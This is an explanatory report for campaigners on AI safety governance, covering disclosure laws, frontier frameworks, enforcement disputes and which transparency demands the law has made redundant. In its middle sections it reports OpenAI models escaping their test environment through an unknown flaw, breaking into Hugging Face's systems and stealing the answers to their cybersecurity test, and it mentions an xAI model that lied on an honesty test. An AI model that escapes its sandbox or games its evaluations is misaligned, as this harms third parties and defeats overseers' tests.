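Anthropic's B for governance covers more than its trust. Only one of the four governance indicators concerns a company's legal structure and mandate, and the other three concern whistleblowing. Reviewers could weigh the four however they liked, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The institute also stopped collecting evidence more than four months before Anthropic filed its trust agreement, so the grade can't reflect what the filing disclosed.

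One of the four indicators used to grade safety frameworks, "risk governance", also covers who is responsible for risk and whether anyone independent oversees it. The institute took these indicators from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ratings of frameworks. A campaigner will learn more from the reviewers' comments, such as their criticism of xAI for having no defined decision-maker, than from the letter grade.

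The index depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose, and the institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify their claims. The institute also has a point of view, since it campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, and one of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which sponsored SB 53. But averaging the reviewers' scores limits any one reviewer's influence, and readers can easily check the comments about missing decision-makers against the frameworks.

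Neither index measures legal compliance. For the 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave reviewers a list of relevant provisions in the EU code and the three state laws, but only as background for their grades. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a legal comparison. It matches passages from more than a dozen companies' documents to the safety measures in the code's third draft, and for most measures it identifies relevant passages from at least five companies.

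That result shows that many of the code's measures had some precedent in the industry. But a relevant passage may fall short of what a measure requires, and Stelling and colleagues declined to judge compliance. Their study also predates the final code, SB 53 and the current frameworks. If a company cites its index grade or this mapping as proof that it follows the law, a campaigner can fairly reply that neither tested legal compliance.

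## What happens when a company departs from what it published

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer breaks the law if it breaks a promise in its frontier AI framework. This duty doesn't cover promises made only in a blog post. For example, OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a new alarm system for model training. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May to comply with SB 53 has no such rule, so OpenAI could extend the 30 minutes to a week without breaching it.

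The company could not safely keep telling the public that the 30-minute limit applied, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers a blog post about managing catastrophic risk. But a company that sincerely announces a rule and later drops it hasn't necessarily misled anyone.

General laws against deception can also apply to a developer's public statements, and SB 53 leaves those laws in place. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under its law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, among other grounds, and sought penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. The case is about harm to users, not a violation of a published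 framework, but Florida, which has no frontier AI law, used its general law to challenge what a developer had told the public about safety.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public accusation that a company had broken its framework came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level could, for example, automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but couldn't rule it out, and that the company was "activating the associated safeguards".

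The Preparedness Framework lists those safeguards in a table. A High rating in cybersecurity calls for stronger security and protection against misuse by outsiders. For "large-scale internal deployment", it also calls for safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

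OpenAI argued that it needed the misalignment safeguards only for a High model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It relied on another column of the table, which lists the risk that a High model could bypass OpenAI's own controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. In a note near the end of the full system card, OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that a High rating was enough to require the safeguards. It promised to clarify the wording in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

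The critics' reading fits the text better, though OpenAI's makes some practical sense, because a misaligned model is less dangerous if it can't act alone for long. The column of safeguards includes other conditions, such as limiting the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal use, but it doesn't mention autonomy. Elsewhere, OpenAI calls for a misalignment report on any model with a High rating in a tracked category. That sentence appears in an entry on long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could argue that it covers only models with that ability, but the condition isn't written there either. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher, writing for The Midas Project, adds that Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

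Even on its own reading, OpenAI had to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. It acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. The evidence in the system card was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in a test by the security company Irregular. But it solved 12 of OpenAI's 15 simulated network attacks, while its predecessor solved eight, and US government testers saw it keep making progress after tens of hours of work.

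OpenAI also handled uncertainty about the two abilities differently. It assumed the model might have High cyber ability because it couldn't rule this out, but treated long-range autonomy as absent when it couldn't measure that reliably. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked this autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

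If the framework did require the misalignment safeguards, OpenAI probably didn't have them. It monitored employees' use of the model only after the fact. OpenAI wrote in the system card that such monitoring wouldn't be adequate for a safeguards report on the risks of internal use.

The outcome could depend on which part of SB 53 the attorney general used. OpenAI's statement about "activating the associated safeguards" might fall under the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, particularly since OpenAI explained its interpretation in the same system card. The duty to comply with a framework has no such exception. If a court accepted the critics' reading, an honest misunderstanding wouldn't excuse the violation, though it might reduce the fine.

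California's attorney general has not publicly taken a side. The office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No lawsuit or settlement over the release appears to have become public by December 2026. The lack of public action doesn't clear OpenAI, since the office may still be investigating or may have decided the case wasn't worth bringing.

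### The dispute over "Critical"

The July dispute concerned the Preparedness Framework's highest rating. A model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it meets either of two descriptions:

- it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help;
- it can devise and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

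OpenAI pledged to "halt further development" at that point until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

On 9 July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated the company's new models High in cybersecurity and reported that in tests they had been unable to carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Nolan (2026) reported in a second article on 25 July that the models had used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then stolen the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test, but that doesn't affect the rating much, because it depends on what a model can do rather than what it will agree to do.

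Calvin thought the unreleased model appeared to meet the Critical definition and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project agreed, on a plain reading of the definition, because the model had worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. But he acknowledged that the words "of all severity levels" left room for doubt, since the flaws in this attack might not have been severe enough.

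Those words appear in only one of the two descriptions. Under the other, the argument would be about whether Hugging Face was well defended and whether the attack was novel. The framework doesn't define either term precisely enough to settle those questions.

OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's question about whether the models were Critical, but promised a technical report after a review overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. On 7 August, OpenAI confirmed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. It also said it couldn't rule out Critical ability in Astra, an upcoming model that had not taken part in the attack. It didn't give a separate rating for the unreleased model that had taken part.

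It is also unclear how OpenAI applied its pledge to halt development to Astra. The company paused Astra work that didn't meet its new security requirements. By 18 August it had also paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run of that type on hold. Some other Astra training continued, which would be consistent with the pledge if OpenAI had already specified the controls that a Critical model needs. OpenAI described many new controls in its two August posts but did not identify them as the promised Critical standard.

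The legal position had changed since February, when The Midas Project argued that SB 53 made the Preparedness Framework binding. In May, OpenAI designated a new document, the Frontier Governance Framework, as its framework under SB 53. It repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of a Critical cyber model almost word for word but leaves out the pledge to halt development. By July, Nolan was describing the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment.

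Even if the unreleased model was Critical and OpenAI kept developing it, the attorney general would have struggled to prove a breach of the duty to comply. The best argument would be that OpenAI allows continued development and internal use when the remaining risk is acceptable, which implies that it shouldn't continue otherwise. But the framework covers internal use only "in some cases".

### What the missing records could settle

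Critics could make both accusations because OpenAI had published its rules, but they couldn't prove either one without the private records of how it applied them. In February, those records included the Safety Advisory Group's assessment of long-range autonomy and the full internal report on safeguards. In the system card's note, OpenAI says it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous. Internal records could show whether OpenAI had always read the framework narrowly or adopted that reading when it noticed that the safeguards were missing.

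The most important records missing in July were any rating of the unreleased model and the name of the person or group that approved it. The Frontier Governance Framework commits OpenAI to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, informed by the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, so such a record should exist for every model the framework covers.

Better records could show what OpenAI knew, who made the decision and whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about it in time to object. The word "novel" would still be imprecise, and a court could interpret the disputed column of safeguards without those records.

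### Who can enforce the rules, and the largest fines

Only the state attorney general can sue for the main fines in California, New York and Illinois. New York and Illinois expressly rule out a private right to sue under their laws. A campaign can send the attorney general a complaint, but it can't sue a developer for breaking the developer's own framework. In the EU, the European Commission imposes the fines.

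Secondary summaries disagree about SB 53's fines, probably because an earlier version of the bill had a higher maximum. Under the enacted text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), fines depend on severity and are capped at $1 million per violation, with no higher cap for repeat violations. New York cut its limits from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* sets the same limits as the amended New York law.

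The table applies the maximum fines to a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue. The EU figure comes from Article 101 of the AI Act.

| Regime | Who can seek or impose the fine | Largest fine for one violation | Share of $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Attorney General | $1 million | 0.005% |
| New York | Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for a later one | 0.005%, then 0.015% |
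| Illinois | Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for a later one | 0.005%, then 0.015% |
| European Union | European Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3%, or $600 million |

A company of this size takes in $1 million, California's maximum penalty, about every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum is 600 times that, or roughly 11 days of revenue.

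The EU fine is much larger, but it is less directly tied to a broken promise. The three state laws punish a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. The Commission can fine a developer for violating the AI Act, giving the Commission misleading information or refusing it access to a model. A departure from the company's framework would be evidence that it violated the Act, but the Commission would still have to prove the violation.

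None of the three state laws explains how to count violations. An attorney general might count a launch that breached the framework as one violation and a misleading statement about that launch as another. Nolan reported that OpenAI could face "millions of dollars in fines" in California, a figure that assumes more than one violation.

Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the new state office can also impose a smaller fine of $1,000 for each day a developer fails to file its disclosure statement or correct false information in it. Illinois's agency has the same power, and the state's attorney general can seek the larger fines if a company misses its yearly audit. The larger fines in all three states apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also avoid misleading statements, but these provisions set no fine for them.

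At the signing of the Illinois law, Attorney General Kwame Raoul said that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", Fisher Phillips reports. Gallagher makes a similar point about California's limit on fines, comparing it with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation. Fines alone are unlikely to deter a company of that size. A lawsuit could still matter, because a court may order a company to hand over internal records, and some could become public, as happened in Musk's case against OpenAI.

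### Whether binding frameworks become vaguer

A company takes a legal risk when it puts a precise promise in a binding framework. Outsiders can easily check such a promise, as an example from before SB 53 shows. In August 2025 xAI pledged not to release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that had scored 71.9 percent. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. If xAI had promised only to release "appropriately honest" models, it would have been much harder to show that it had broken its promise.

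OpenAI's two frameworks are the best evidence that binding documents become vaguer. For a High cyber model, the Preparedness Framework lists particular safeguards, including the misalignment safeguards at issue in February. For a model at the matching level, the Frontier Governance Framework commits OpenAI only to "appropriate" measures. OpenAI published this legal framework three months after the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint and left out the sentence at issue, though this doesn't prove that the complaint was the reason. Anthropic's two documents differ in the same way.

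In other ways, OpenAI's legal framework is stricter. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal framework uses SB 53's lower thresholds of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't track separately, although OpenAI calls much of its approach to these risks exploratory. The law appears to have led OpenAI to consider more risks but make weaker commitments about each one.

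Google DeepMind's framework suggests that binding documents do not always become vaguer. The company appears to use one document both to comply with the law and to set out its own policy, so any detail it adds may become binding. It still added a new set of capability levels in certain areas in April 2026, according to a later update to its announcement of the framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). The same version introduced the company's vague section on governance, so the framework became more specific about dangerous capabilities than about who decides what to do about them.

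Companies also weaken promises that the law doesn't enforce. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its voluntary policy the core commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A company that found such a capability would have had to slow down while its competitors continued. That pressure came from competition and would have existed without SB 53.

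The changes since January 2026 suggest that companies respond to binding rules more often by moving precise promises into voluntary documents than by dropping those promises. But the evidence comes from only a few companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic both had detailed policies before the law applied.

### How departures come to light

OpenAI's own system card provided much of the evidence for the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint. The Midas Project also compares companies' releases with their policies and publishes apparent violations on its website Watchtower. In February 2026 it examined an updated version of Google's Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3. The updated version scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google's framework calls for a new evaluation after a "material increase in performance". Gallagher reports that Google first replied that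 its evaluations of the older model applied, then said it had done additional ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, which led The Midas Project to suspect that the updated mode had been running on a new model. The public evidence supports that suspicion but doesn't prove it.

In the July incident, Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI released a technical report on 26 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but outsiders learned of the warnings only after Hugging Face had been attacked.

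Official routes are limited for now. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers, but under AGORA's text of SB 53 it only "may" review those from the public. Illinois's yearly audits should help from 2028, because each audit report must address whether the company substantially complied and any material deviations, according to Morrison Foerster. But Gallagher expects Anthropic would pass an audit of its legal framework, since in Gallagher's view the company designed the framework to be easy to follow.

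Employees can often see a departure before anyone else, so they need to know which disclosures could get them fired. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

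The three researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, one of the outside groups that evaluate OpenAI's models. He replied that talking to METR was part of his job. In their public letter, the three also said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

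SB 53 may offer little protection for conversations with an outside evaluator such as METR, which isn't among the recipients covered by its whistleblower rules. The researchers would have a stronger claim if they had also reported a danger or violation to a covered recipient, such as a manager, and could show that the report contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

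The public can't yet tell which account is right. OpenAI's rules on what staff may share with evaluators would show whether the researchers had reason to think their conduct was allowed, and the investigation's findings would show what OpenAI believes they did.

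## Deciding which demands the law has made redundant

A campaign's demand can still be useful when a law requires companies to publish what it asks for. The law may not apply to the company in question, or the company may be able to comply by publishing something vague. Campaigners can check whether a demand is redundant by asking six questions in order. It is redundant only if every answer is favourable. Otherwise, the first unfavourable answer identifies the gap.

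### The six questions

1. Does the law cover this developer? For the AI laws, check the size of the training run, the group's revenue and the date the duty starts. Older laws depend on other facts, such as whether the company sells shares to the public or a charity controls it. A developer that no law covers owes nothing, so the campaign has to ask for the whole document.

2. Does the law require the fact itself, or only a description of the company's approach? One way to tell is to draft the vaguest document that would still comply. If the draft can leave out the fact, the answer is unfavourable. Under SB 53's paragraph on internal governance, a few sentences about review meetings would probably be enough.

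3. Is the answer public? If it goes only to a regulator, the company has already done the work of writing it, which makes a refusal to publish harder to defend.

4. Has the company published it? Look for the sentence that contains the fact, because a document with the right title may not include it. The search can also save a campaign from asking for something it already has. For instance, campaigners might want to know who sits on the committee that can challenge the trust's choice for one of Anthropic's board seats. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article about the company's S-1, names one member, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei. If the law requires a fact and the company hasn't published it, the campaign may have found a violation and can complain to the authority in charge.

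5. Can anyone enforce the duty? Campaign groups usually can't sue, so the answer is favourable if an official or an investor can. The White House accord fails here because it is voluntary.

6. Will the duty last? Legislators can repeal any statute, so that possibility alone shouldn't count. An unfavourable answer needs a specific threat, such as a federal bill close to passing that would override the state's law.

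A company's governance can change while its disclosure duties stay the same. Lichtenberg explains that the founders' special share in Anthropic disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders left in it for 90 days. After that, according to KSL, the board will divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms. A campaign that learned in 2026 who could outvote whom at Anthropic would have to check again after these changes.

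Anthropic and OpenAI have published their whistleblowing policies, but no law requires them to. The law therefore has not made a demand for those policies redundant, even though anyone can already read them. A campaign could ask both companies to commit to keeping the policies public.

### The ten items at three developers

The table applies the second and third questions to one governance body at each of three developers, as of December 2026. For Anthropic, the body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. For OpenAI, it is the Safety and Security Committee, and for Google DeepMind the Launch Review forum, which approves model releases. The cells use four labels:

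- Public under AI law: an AI statute or the EU's Code of Practice requires the company to publish most of the answer.
- Public under other law: company, charity or securities law, or an agreement with officials under one of those laws, has made most of the answer public.
- Regulator-only: an authority receives much of the answer, or can request records that the company must keep.
- Not required: no binding rule produces more than a fragment of the answer.

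If more than one label fits, the cell shows the most public one. Voluntary publication doesn't count. All three companies have signed the EU code, so it applies in every column.

| Item | Anthropic (trust) | OpenAI (committee) | Google DeepMind (forum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Founding document | Public under other law | Not required | Not required |
| 2. Members, appointment and removal | Public under other law | Not required | Not required |
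| 3. Financial interests and ties | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| 4. Decisions it can take or block | Public under other law | Public under other law | Regulator-only |
| 5. Information it must receive | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| 6. Override, amendment and dissolution | Public under other law | Not required | Not required |
| 7. Staff and budget | Not required | Not required | Not required |
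| 8. Record of its use of power | Regulator-only | Regulator-only | Regulator-only |
| 9. Employees' access | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| 10. Outside verification | Not required | Regulator-only | Not required |

| Label | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public under AI law | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Public under other law | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Regulator-only | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
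| Not required | 5 | 7 | 8 | 20 |

AI law makes none of the 30 answers public. Only the demands in the five cells labelled "public under other law" could be redundant, and four of those cells are for Anthropic.

Anthropic leads because it decided to sell shares, which began trading on 19 November 2026, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). OpenAI's column could improve in the same way if it files an S-1. Google DeepMind's probably won't, because its parent group has been listed since 2004 and its regular filings don't have to describe an internal forum. Campaigners who want to know who can stop a launch at Google DeepMind will have to rely on stronger AI laws or persuade the company to disclose it.

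### The close calls

Some of these labels depend on which body a campaign chooses. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and its agreements with the attorneys general explain who appoints and removes the company's directors. They are less clear about who can dismiss a member of the safety committee, and they don't contain the rules for changing the committee's powers. The table covers the committee because it is the body that can halt a release. If the table covered the company's board instead, item 2 would be labeled public under other law.

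On a generous reading, OpenAI has answered item 4, because the public terms establish that the committee can halt a release, which is the most important part of the answer. Asking for the committee's powers in general would therefore be redundant, but campaigns could still usefully ask for a definition of "safety and security", which the terms don't give.

Anthropic's S-1 makes item 3 look more settled than it is. The filing describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", and the trust's share pays them nothing. That covers their interest in Anthropic, but not whether a trustee owns part of a chip supplier, as one of OpenAI's directors did.

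A close reading of the exhibits could change the label for item 5. They may contain the right to information that Morley and colleagues described in 2023. If they also contain a rule on which incidents and test results must reach the trustees, the label becomes "public under other law" and the total for that label rises to six.

Item 8 is unusual for Anthropic because the trust's main power is to elect and remove directors. A listed company has to announce a director's departure, so the public would learn if the trust removed one. An objection the trustees raised in private, or a removal they considered and dropped, would stay hidden. The EU code gives the AI Office access to records of key risk decisions, which could include the trust's vote on a Risk Report. The label is therefore "regulator-only", although the AI Office might find little about the trust in those records.

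The "regulator-only" label is also more favorable than the evidence supports for OpenAI's item 10. The attorneys general monitor whether the company keeps its agreements with them, but nobody outside their offices knows how much they examine.

For item 4, the AI Office should receive Google DeepMind's account of who oversees risk and how the company decided to proceed with each released model. Google's public framework doesn't contain this account. A developer that hasn't signed the code, such as Meta, would be harder to label.

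New York's stricter wording could move item 4 for Google DeepMind into the first row of the count in 2027, if officials interpret it to mean that a framework should name whoever makes the launch decision. Illinois's audits might have a similar effect on item 10 from 2028, at least for safety staff. The labels should stay as they are until an official or a court adopts such a reading.

### "Publish a safety framework"

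The demand is redundant for the three developers in the table. SB 53 requires them to publish the document itself on their websites, and each has published one. California's attorney general can enforce this duty, and New York and Illinois have passed laws with similar duties that start later. A federal law could displace all three state laws, but the proposal that DLA Piper described in July 2026 was still a discussion draft.

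The demand for a published framework isn't redundant for every developer. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that four of the nine developers it graded had not published one: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai. For these four, the first question matters most. Alibaba's revenue is far above California's threshold, so the remaining issue is whether it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Mistral has signed the EU code, which requires signatories to publish a summary only under certain conditions. The code, in Zacherl's edition, also lets smaller signatories put less detail in the Model Reports they send to the AI Office. Unless Mistral crosses California's thresholds, a campaign still has good reason to ask it for a framework.

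Adding the word "detailed" changes the verdict for the covered companies too. "Publish a detailed safety framework" fails the second question in California because SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail.

### "Publish the trust agreement"

Until October 2026 this demand failed at the second question. As loops noted that month, no law required the trust to make public filings about itself. Even the press was unsure what the trust could do. Four days before the S-1 filing, Bilanz said the trust could block important decisions, but according to the S-1 it has no authority over daily management or strategy.

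Anthropic's filing to sell shares changed which demands the law has made redundant. Securities law now covers the company, the agreement is public, and investors can enforce the rules in court.

The fourth question still takes some work to answer. Anthropic marked each redaction in its commercial contracts with asterisks in square brackets, according to Rijo. A campaigner can search the trust agreement for the same mark, then look for references to agreements that Anthropic didn't file. Under earlier versions of the certificate, for example, certain matters needed the approval of either 61 percent of the directors or a director chosen by investors, but the list of those matters was in a secret agreement, as loops recalls.

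The answer to the sixth question is mixed. Anthropic can't realistically take back a document that thousands of investors have downloaded, but it can amend the agreement, and it may not have to announce an amendment that it considers immaterial to shareholders. The trust agreement for Meta's Oversight Board is a better model. Its front page gives the date of the original, October 2019, and the dates of the restatement and amendment that followed in June and December 2025, so a reader can see at once whether an older copy is out of date.

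The demand to "publish the trust agreement" is therefore redundant for the text Anthropic filed, and campaigners who still make it will look as if they haven't read the filing. A promise to publish every later change is still worth asking for. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) could only raise the suspicion that the trust was weak, but critics can now argue from the actual terms. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), points out that trustees who disagree with the directors would have to go through the effort of removing them, and might not be able to remove a majority. Publishing more documents wouldn't fix that, so anyone who thinks the trust should have more power now needs to demand a structural change.

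A demand worded the same way would achieve nothing at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which have no such trust. The equivalent document at OpenAI is the September 2024 board resolution on the safety committee's powers. No law requires OpenAI to publish that resolution, so a demand for its publication fails at the second question.

### "Publish each occasion on which the safety committee objected to a release"

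A campaign must first choose the right committee. At OpenAI it is the Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL. The trust had elected both as directors. The committee is separate from the trust, so Anthropic could answer a question about one with a true statement about the other.

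No regime requires a company to publish these objections.

- California. A transparency report can leave out a committee's objection, and a blocked model needs no report. The statute, reproduced by Public.law, does encourage companies to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice, but it states that they don't have to.
- New York and Illinois. Both copied California's transparency report. Their incident reports concern dangerous events, and a disagreement about a launch isn't one.
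- European Union. The Code's rules on explaining launches and recording key decisions come closest to the demand, but the full explanation and the records are for the AI Office, not the public.
- Securities law. A listed company may have to report an expensive delay, but it can do so without mentioning a committee.
- OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general. Officials may hear about objections in their private meetings with the company's leaders.
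- White House accord. A board committee is to receive reports on safety controls, and the companies haven't promised to publish its response.

The law has not made this demand redundant for any developer. In the United States, it fails the redundancy test at the second question, because a company can meet every public duty without recording a single objection. In the EU, it fails at the third.

The little the public knows about such objections came from Zico Kolter's testimony about OpenAI's committee. A campaign directed at Anthropic could quote the foreword to the company's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which Daniela Amodei writes that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work". The next edition could report how many times the trustees or the board's safety committee objected to a release, and how the company responded.

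### Whether to repeat a demand that is already law

Some campaigners will want to keep a redundant demand on their list, partly because a public demand can reach developers that the law doesn't. A letter asking every developer for a safety framework applies to Mistral and DeepSeek as well as OpenAI, and readers can compare their replies.

Another reason is that legal requirements can be struck down or cancelled. The coalition Publish What You Pay had campaigned since 2002 for oil and mining companies to publish their payments to governments, and in 2010 Congress required this of companies listed in the United States. A court threw out the first detailed rule in 2013, and Congress cancelled its replacement in February 2017, before any company had to report under it. Similar European laws stayed in force, so some of the same companies published their payments anyway. If campaigners had stopped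 asking once Congress acted, they would have had to rebuild their case from the beginning.

A company's own promise may survive the repeal of a law, but it is a weaker protection. Ortutay recalls that Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus. The motto wasn't legally binding, and critics accuse the company of abandoning it. Several AI developers have dropped voluntary promises to pause dangerous work. Still, a company that has publicly promised to keep publishing would have to explain itself if it stopped. Stopping would be especially awkward for Anthropic, because one of the five goals in its *Public Benefit Report* is for AI safety to become "a universal practice backstopped by law".

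Repeating a demand can also help to enforce a law. A campaign that keeps asking about a duty is likely to notice a breach, as The Midas Project did when it accused OpenAI of violating its own framework. Gadinis expects a similar effect from Anthropic's stock market listing. In his view, listed companies disclose more because many people ask them questions, and they answer partly to win investors' trust and partly to obey the law.

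The main argument against repeating demands that the law already meets is that a campaign has limited influence. Journalists may report only one or two of its demands, and a company under pressure may agree to only one. Not For Private Gain seems to have reasoned this way. Its September 2026 list for OpenAI's progress report concentrated on facts that the published agreements had left open, and didn't ask again for a safety framework, which California had already required OpenAI to publish.

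A redundant demand also lets the company take credit for obeying the law. If a campaign lists five demands and the first is "publish a safety framework", OpenAI can reply that it has met the campaign's leading request and promise to consider the rest. Readers who don't know the law would think OpenAI had made a concession. A 2005 EU consumer directive bans traders from a similar tactic, presenting rights that customers already have by law as a distinctive feature of their offer. The ban doesn't cover a company's replies to campaigners, so campaigners have to prevent the problem themselves by leaving the demand out or stating that the law already requires it.

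For a developer that the law covers, the arguments against repeating a demand are stronger. The company has published the document, an official can enforce the duty, and the campaign can press the company by checking its compliance instead. A campaign should still make the demand in full to developers the law doesn't cover, because those developers have no equivalent legal duty.

Duties that haven't started yet need different treatment. A federal law could displace Illinois's audit requirement before it produces any reports, so a campaign should ask companies now to commit to publishing their audit reports even if Illinois can no longer require it.

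## Writing the demands that remain

Of the 30 answers counted above, 25 don't have to be made public, so each company decides whether to publish them. A campaign that wants those answers has to make publishing more attractive to the company than staying silent. Economists have studied this choice since the early 1980s, mostly in companies deciding what to tell investors or customers. Their models help explain why some demands work better than others.

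### Why companies stay silent

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that, in a simple enough market, buyers can infer from a company's silence that its product is poor. *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a research survey by Dranove and Jin (2010), explains the argument. Suppose companies know how good their products are and can prove it at no cost, and buyers know this. The company with the best product publishes its proof first, because buyers would otherwise think the product was average. Buyers then think less of the companies that are still silent, so the second-best company publishes too. This continues until only the company with the worst product has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process unravelling.

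The same reasoning applies to a safety committee. Governance strength could be scored from 0, for a committee that can do nothing, to 1, for one that management cannot overrule. If companies are spread evenly along this scale and only those above 0.8 publish their committee's rules, the rest average 0.4, so any of them scoring above 0.4 would look better if it published. Once those companies publish, the average among the rest falls to 0.2, and more companies have a reason to publish too.

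In practice many companies stay silent. One explanation, which Robert Verrecchia developed in 1983, is that disclosure has a cost, such as legal risk or help to a competitor. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out the mathematics for Stanford students. A company publishes only if its true strength, minus the cost c, is at least as high as the rating outsiders give to silent companies. At the threshold T, a company gains equally from publishing and from silence:

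T − c = the average strength of companies below T

On an even scale from 0 to 1, that average is T/2, so T = 2c.

Suppose a campaign also penalizes silence, through bad press or awkward questions from staff. If that penalty is s, a silent company at the threshold gets T/2 − s. Setting this equal to T − c, its payoff from disclosing, gives T = 2(c − s), and companies below that level stay silent. Both c and s use the same units as the scale.

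| Cost of publishing (c) | Cost of silence (s) | Companies that stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | Weakest 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | Weakest 20% |
| 0.1 | 0 | Weakest 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | None |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | All |

In the second row, the campaign's pressure alone would lower the threshold only from 0.4 to 0.3. But as companies leave the silent group, outsiders think less of those that remain, which lowers the threshold further, to 0.2. The third row matters just as much to someone drafting a demand, because it shows that making the demand easier to meet has the same effect as the pressure, even with no campaign.

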